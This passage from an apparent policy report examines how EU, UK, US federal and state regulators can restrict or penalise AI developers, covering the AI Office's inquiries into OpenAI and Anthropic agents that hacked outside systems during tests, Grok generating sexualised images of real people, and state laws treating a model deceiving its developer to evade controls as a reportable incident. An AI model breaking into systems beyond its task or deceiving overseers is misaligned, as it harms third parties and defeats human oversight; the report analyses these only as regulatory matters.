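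The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's article gives August 29. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues.

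When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", but he announced no such measure. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry into the hacks public on 14 October. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. The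 Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

The Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. No evaluation, binding commitment, fine or restriction under these powers has become public.

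The Commission has acted slowly so far. In December it was still assessing the companies' answers about incidents they had themselves disclosed in July, whereas the Commerce Department took two models offline within hours. But the companies dealing with the Commission know which law applies, and they have had time to reply. No emergency that would justify interim measures seems to have arisen, so the record is weak evidence of how fast the Commission could act if it had to.

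### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence because the hacks happened during tests. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recital quoted by gdpr.blog.hu (2024) likewise excludes models used only for research and prototyping before their release. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued that testing is therefore outside the Commission's powers.

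The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strong for a model that was already on the EU market when the test went wrong, because its developer had Article 55 duties at the time, but much weaker for an experimental model that the company never offered in Europe.

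Timing is another difficulty. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed the hacks. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission could avoid the problem by focusing on what the companies failed to correct after 2 August, or on any misleading answers to its requests.

If the companies' interpretation prevails, the Commission will have little control over the internal deployment of models that never reach European customers. A chief executive could keep the company's most dangerous model in-house without having to satisfy the AI Office.

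### Older models and a small regulator

Companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The most capable models are nearly all newer, which limits the effect of this extra time on safety.

The AI Office also needs people who can test a frontier model as well as its developer can. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was expanding the office when enforcement began, and Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment. It can hire outside experts in the meantime, including members of the scientific panel. But an authority that cannot yet run difficult tests itself will find it harder to show the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs before requiring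 a developer to reduce a risk.

### Trade pressure and the option to stay out of Europe

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies and, according to Stan's article on the new powers, has threatened tariffs. Trade pressure does not change the Commission's legal authority, but it could make commissioners hesitate to recall a leading American model, since the retaliation might fall on European carmakers or farmers. A binding commitment from the company would be easier to defend than a recall, and the company would probably prefer it.

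The Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, the company could still sell it in the United States, although it might change the product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. A company can also avoid most of the Commission's powers by not launching in Europe. Few companies would give up such a large market permanently, but a developer could release a model elsewhere first and wait to see how strict the AI Office is.

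Europeans may have to wait for a model even if the Commission has never restricted it, and the Commission cannot order a company to supply one. Anthropic's European customers lost Fable 5 in June, when the company switched it off because of a decision made in Washington. The AI Act gave the Commission no power to bring it back.

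## Privacy, online-safety and consumer regulators that stop a product

In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator used an ordinary data-protection law to get ChatGPT switched off across the country, more than three years before the European Commission could order an AI model off the market. Other authorities have since stopped AI products or forced changes to them under laws on personal data, illegal images and consumer protection. These authorities can act within days if a product causes a harm that their law already covers, but these laws seldom apply to disputes over whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

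### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *Raccolta illecita di dati, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the president of the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

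The Italian order took effect when OpenAI received it. It restricted only the processing of data about people in Italy, but ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access throughout the country. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company believed it was following privacy law but would defer to the Italian government. OpenAI could limit the shutdown to one country because the order applied to users based on their location. Anthropic did not have that option in June 2026 because the Commerce Department's order depended on users' nationality.

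OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and the company then asked it to lift the order. The reply, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, including

- a public explanation of how it used personal data for training;
- tools for people to object to that use, and to have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted;
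- a different legal basis for training on users' data;
- an age gate for everyone connecting from Italy.

The other two were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the nine required OpenAI to withdraw or retrain a model.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave EU citizens a new form to keep their data out of training. The order therefore changed the product for people in other EU countries too.

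### The fine that a Rome court annulled

The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found, among other things, that the company had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, and had never run the information campaign. It also ordered OpenAI to pay for a new six-month campaign.

A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision a year later. The court based its judgment on which country's authority had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act for its own territory. The Irish authority formally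 recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge disagreed. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the EU's data protection board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no one has made a final decision. She accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the case, but held that it should then have handed the case to Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

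The ruling gives a foreign company a reason to open an office in a country whose regulator it prefers, even during an investigation. It does less to protect the company from an urgent block, because the GDPR lets a national authority bypass the one-stop shop in exceptional circumstances and impose provisional measures on its own territory. These can last up to three months, about three times as long as ChatGPT was offline.

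### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a chatbot that became very popular in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, for what purposes, on what legal basis and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, according to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and issued an order the same day, 30 January.

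Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) restricted DeepSeek on the same legal ground as in the ChatGPT case, and again the order took effect on receipt. But this limitation was "definitive" rather than provisional, and the order listed no conditions for DeepSeek's return. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, which stopped new downloads but did not affect the website or phones that already had the app. No court ruling on the order seems to be public.

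DeepSeek's legal argument was weak because the GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Its practical position was stronger because an Italian authority can seize little from a company without offices or assets in Italy. DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, so an Italian business could keep running the model on its own computers.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, changed its privacy policy and returned in late April. It later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law and had opened a case about DeepSeek's poor warnings that its chatbot makes things up. DeepSeek offered clearer warnings, and the authority made the offer binding. DeepSeek evidently responded better to a small, specific demand than to a complete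 ban.

### The response to sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could post someone's photograph and have Grok edit it to undress the person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

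Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines within days, all under general laws on online content. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X two notices that month and thought its replies relied too much on users to report images. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later in January, after the company promised changes. Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February.

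On 9 January, the day before the first block, X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. By 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries were pressing X at the same time, so it is hard to say which of them caused the changes.

#### Ofcom

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including before significant changes to their service, and to take proportionate steps to keep such content away from users. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever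 is greater. It cannot block a site itself, but in the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop serving it.

Ofcom's case on Grok is still open after nine months, without even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. Investigators found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case to focus on illegal content.

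The Act also does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). Ofcom said gaps of this kind prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, as opposed to the Grok account on X.

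SpaceXAI changed the standalone service anyway after talks with Ofcom. In January it blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, and it later stopped UK users from making pornography with Grok or having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. Like the White House with GPT-5.6, Ofcom got these changes without issuing an order. It had more leverage than the law on chatbots gave it because it was also investigating X, another Musk business, under a statute that clearly applied.

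The changes did not entirely work. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

It has become harder for companies to withhold evidence from Ofcom. On 30 October the High Court rejected a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to the regulator's demands for data on content moderation, in a case separate from the Grok investigation. X had called the demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*.

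#### The European Commission

The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In January it ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder reported in *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month.

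X appears to have a good case to answer. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had filed. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The investigation was still undecided in early December. The Commission could have ordered interim measures, but no such order over Grok has become public.

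An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will solve the problem when the Commission has not finished enforcing the existing ones. Her doubt is reasonable, because child sexual abuse material is the most clearly illegal content, and a regulator that needs most of a year to deal with it will struggle with content whose illegality is disputed.

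### What a national block changes if users can evade it

Anyone can get around a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries during the Italian ban. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly over the same period. The developers were unusually good at getting around the block, so the study probably overstates how quickly ordinary users did so.

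The block was still effective against OpenAI, which could not openly sell to Italian customers until it had satisfied the Garante. Most of the concessions described above came from companies that wanted to regain a market or avoid losing one, and a few people using VPNs did little to change that. Privacy notices and age gates also reach most users, even if some avoid them.

Blocking nine users in ten achieves a great deal when a regulator wants fewer teenagers to see something, or fewer undressed photographs in circulation. It does little against the worst risks, such as one skilled group using a model to attack a power grid, because that group will have a VPN.

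### Model deletion and other remedies of the US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general American law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

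The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It negotiates or imposes an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. To stop something quickly, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an injunction.

The FTC's most drastic remedy for AI is to make a company delete a model. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, when for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum had also used faces from customers' photographs to train recognition software, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photographs, the face data it had taken without consent and the models it had trained with them; if it had deleted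 only the data, it would have kept most of what it had gained.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar remedy in December 2023. It had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged thousands of customers, some of whom employees then followed, searched or accused. The FTC treated this as unfair. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and had to delete the images and any models built from them. The order did not take the system out of use, because Rite Aid had already stopped using it in 2020.

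Deleting a frontier model would be extremely expensive, because developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model and would probably have to train it again. A regulator could win large concessions just by threatening deletion. But Everalbum and Rite Aid both settled, so no court decided in either case how far the remedy extends. A judge might hesitate to destroy a model worth billions of dollars because a small part of its data was unlawful. The remedy is also of little use against a model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to its data.

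Courts also expect FTC orders to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" would have the same defect, so the FTC would have to name the safeguards, and it has few people who could design them.

A change of government can undo these orders too. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told the agency to review past actions that might burden AI innovation.

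### The FTC investigation of AI companies

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an investigation of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. In mid-October the FTC confirmed to CBS News that it had sent both companies subpoenas (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

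The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC reportedly also wants sworn testimony from senior executives. It plans to send demands to other companies later, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. No complaint, settlement or order has become public.

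The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, in which the FTC would compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. An unfairness case over the hacks would be harder. The FTC has often used unfairness against companies that failed to protect their own customers' data, but here the AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The FTC would have to show that this injured consumers, or was likely to. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. He also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so he is both investigating the companies and advising the president on how to treat them.

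State officials can bring their own consumer cases. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken consumer-protection laws. According to The News' headline, the suit is about young people's safety and mental health.

### Why these laws seldom reach catastrophic risk

Suppose a company's executives approve a model even though some of its testers think it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Garante could intervene only over the use of personal data. Ofcom would have to show first that the service fell under the Online Safety Act, and then that the problem was illegal content or harm to children. The FTC's statute is the most promising, because an unfair practice need only be "likely" to cause substantial injury. But the FTC would have to prove that likelihood to a judge before any injury had occurred, while the company's experts disputed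 it. All three regulators would have little basis for acting if the company used the model only internally.

A regulator worried about a model's dangerous abilities could block it over its privacy notice or age checks. That might keep the model off the market for a few weeks, but it would invite a legal challenge if the officials' real motive became known. The company could also end the block by fixing the stated problem, and the model would return with its dangerous abilities unchanged.

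## Making a company's own safety programme legally binding

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Each law leaves the company to write its own safety programme but lets the state seek penalties if the company does not follow it. None expressly allows officials to stop a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California came closer in 2025, when they made OpenAI's restructuring conditional on a safety committee that could halt releases.

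### Three laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety programme, called a "frontier AI framework" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because the developer must comply with its own programme, departing from it violates state law.

The programme must cover ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of internal deployment. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding because it requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence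 Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must have a programme. The laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, so in practice they reach "any major frontier developer in the world", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

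The main differences are in timing, audits and penalties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares in detail.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the programme and audits |
| Is breaking the company's own programme a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
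| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

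When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. An incident generally counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach may therefore not have qualified, even though it led to investigations in Washington and Brussels.

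### Whether a state can stop a release

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. California had similarly cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

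Under laws in New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. This rule differs from a safety licence because the laws do not require officials to judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement. In New York, a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which would not delay any launch.

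A state might still use older laws to get a court to stop a release. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against "unlawful" business practices, and courts have long allowed such cases to rest on the breach of another statute. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could argue that releasing a model in breach of the company's programme is an unlawful practice, and ask a judge to order the company to follow the programme. New York's attorney general has a similar power against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

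The company would reply that legislators chose a capped penalty and no injunction. No court seems to have ruled on this question. The remedies that the law preserves give the state a reasonable argument, but a judge might hesitate to take a popular product offline under a law that its sponsors presented as a transparency measure.

### Auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. From 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, an independent auditor must examine each year whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its programme. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment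 cannot depend on the result.

This kind of audit can show that an executive ignored a failed test. It is less useful if the test was too easy, because the auditor has to check only whether the company followed its programme, not whether the programme is any good. The law also lets the company redact the report it gives to the state. The audit is annual, so it may not reveal a bad release until months afterwards.

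Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 could help. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls his bill, SB 813, the first framework of its kind in the country. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so most of the demand for auditors may come from Illinois.

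### Releasing a model after a failed test

Suppose a company's published programme forbids it to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless its safeguards pass a particular test. The safeguards fail the test, and the chief executive releases the model anyway.

Under SB 53, a company that fails to comply with its own safety programme breaks the law. It also has to publish a summary of its test results by the time it releases the model. An honest summary gives the attorney general much of the evidence of the violation, while a materially misleading one is probably a second violation. The company may redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it has to explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

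The law's whistleblower rules protect the staff who ran the test. They can report the violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. If they use the company's anonymous internal channel instead, the company must share their report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. The board should therefore hear about the failed test even if the chief executive would rather it didn't.

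But the model stays on sale while all this happens. The attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the leading developers, whereas the EU's ceiling for large companies is 3 per cent. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so California's attorney general might argue that each day on the market is a separate one, but could not be sure of winning. A chief executive who expected the release to earn hundreds of millions of dollars would worry more about the publicity and possible lawsuits than about the penalty.

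The company might also deny that it broke its programme. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. No penalty over the release seems to have been made public. A vague programme is easier to defend than a precise one, so making programmes binding gives companies a reason to write them loosely. A programme that makes test results only one factor in the chief executive's judgement might not be breached in this example.

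#### If the company amends its programme the day before

The easiest way for a company to avoid a test required by its own programme is to delete the requirement. SB 53 lets a company change its programme whenever it likes and gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. New York and Illinois have the same rule. On a literal reading, the company could remove the test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public about the change weeks later. Companies do make large changes, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

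The attorney general would have several possible replies:

- The programme has to describe how the company updates it. If the company's own procedure requires the board's approval, as Anthropic's does, a chief executive who changes the text alone has broken the programme in another way.
- The law bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that leaves the old version on its website while relying on the new one may breach that ban.
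- The justification must also be truthful. Citing new scientific evidence when the real reason was the launch date would be risky, particularly if internal messages show it.

None of these would help if a company's board properly approves weakening the programme and the company publishes the change at once with a candid explanation. The chief executive may then release the model without violating SB 53. A minimum notice period before changes took effect would close much of this gap, because regulators, customers and employees could object before the release. It would also delay sensible corrections, so legislators would need to exempt changes that make a programme stricter.

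### Deception law

Consumer-protection law gives states and the FTC another way to enforce a safety promise, even where no AI statute applies. The FTC has enforced privacy policies this way since the late 1990s. Companies generally did not have to write those policies, but the FTC could bring a deception case if a company promised to keep customers' data private and then sold it.

A safety programme is a harder case because much of it concerns the future. A promise that a company meant in January does not become a lie because the company changes its mind in June. The state would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after abandoning it. The promise would also have to be specific enough for a court to check, such as "we will not release a model that fails this test", because a statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be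 false.

The promise also has to matter to customers. An ordinary ChatGPT user has probably never read the Preparedness Framework, but a hospital or bank choosing a supplier might have. A company that cites its safety programme in sales documents links the programme to the purchase itself. California's false-advertising law covers misleading statements made with the intent to sell goods or services, according to the text in Deceptive Patterns' *California’s False Advertising Law, CAL. BUS. & PROF CODE § 17500*. The ban in SB 53 is easier to use against a safety programme because the state does not have to prove an intent to sell anything, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

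In the example above, deception law would make a secret amendment riskier for the company than an open one, because customers would still believe the old promise. An open amendment would mostly protect the company against claims by later customers. Even if the state won, the natural remedy would be an order to stop making the false claim. The company could comply by correcting its website and leaving the model on sale, although it might also have to compensate people it had misled.

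Investors have a similar claim under securities law if a company misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. This has become more relevant to Anthropic since it went public in November.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had unusual leverage over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and state attorneys general protect charitable assets. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. To turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, OpenAI needed both officials not to challenge the plan in court.

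The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Their main conditions on safety were that

- the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors;
- on safety and security questions, those directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and ignore the financial interests of shareholders;
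- the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair does not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings;
- the committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The last condition covers a case that SB 53 does not. If Sam Altman loosened the Preparedness Framework to release a model, he would have complied with the programme, but the committee could still stop the release. OpenAI had already announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. After October 2025 the company could no longer withdraw that power without breaking commitments to two law-enforcement officials, who had also obtained a right to advance notice of significant governance changes.

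Under these terms, the attorneys general cannot order a halt themselves and depend on the committee to use its power. The committee's members come from the Foundation's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's, and Altman sits on both. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also serve on the company's board, which is a modest amount of independence. The events of November 2023 also suggest that part-time directors would struggle to hold out against a popular chief executive and most of the staff. There seems to be no public record of the committee halting a release over management's objection, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how it would behave.

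Officials could not easily repeat this at other companies. Anthropic, Google and Meta were never charities, so they have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

### Removing the executive

American bank regulators can remove a bank's chief executive. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1818(e), the regulator must show three things: that the executive committed misconduct, such as breaking the law or running the bank unsafely; that the misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the executive; and that the executive was dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The executive normally gets a hearing before removal and can appeal to a federal court, but the regulator can suspend an executive immediately to protect the bank. A removed executive generally cannot work at another insured bank without permission.

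Regulators' power to penalise executives often takes effect late. John Stumpf ran Wells Fargo while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. He accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty in January 2020, more than three years after he had resigned.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must go through a court, and its case must concern securities. It sued Elon Musk in September 2018 after he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC alleged this was false and asked the court to bar him from running any public company. Musk settled two days later without admitting wrongdoing. He gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years but remained chief executive. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors and supervise his public statements about the company.

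The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises also changed how the company was governed. Facebook had to pay $5 billion and create an independent privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify personally every quarter that the company was complying. A false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Similar terms in an AI case would make it harder for a chief executive to claim not to have known about a failed test.

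The three state laws and the EU's AI Act do not let a regulator remove an AI company's chief executive. The Illinois audit comes closest to judging a company's leadership, because the auditor examines how the company has empowered its senior compliance staff. However, the auditor can only recommend changes.

There is a good argument for adding a power to remove executives. Shareholders pay a company's fines, whereas an executive who could lose their career has a personal reason to take a failed test seriously. But a government could also use the power against a cautious executive. Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering the military when Dario Amodei refused to drop two restrictions, and a vague removal power would have given officials like Hegseth another threat to use. Limiting removal to cases of dishonesty or disregard for safety, as in banking, and allowing a hearing and an appeal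 would offer some protection. Removing a chief executive also would not by itself take a model out of use, and the successor might make the same decision.

### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the act as the first major state AI law to pass despite the order.

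The order did not cancel any state law. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and pre-emption clauses in later bills are still proposals. Without a pre-emption statute, the administration has to persuade judges that the state laws conflict with existing federal law or with the Constitution.

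On policy, it argues that a few large states should not set rules for a national industry, and that developers may have to follow dozens of conflicting regimes while competing with China. State leaders reply that they acted because the federal government had not. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Newsom had defended SB 53 on similar grounds when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

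These three laws share most of their definitions and duties, so the worry about conflicting rules, though reasonable in general, is weak here. Latham & Watkins told developers that already comply in California and New York to expect no significant new spending on the Illinois law for more than a year. The states can also designate a federal standard as equivalent and accept compliance with it. California and New York can do this for incident reporting, and Illinois can do it more broadly. The Illinois equivalent must require independent audits, so the June executive order on testing, which is voluntary, probably would not qualify.

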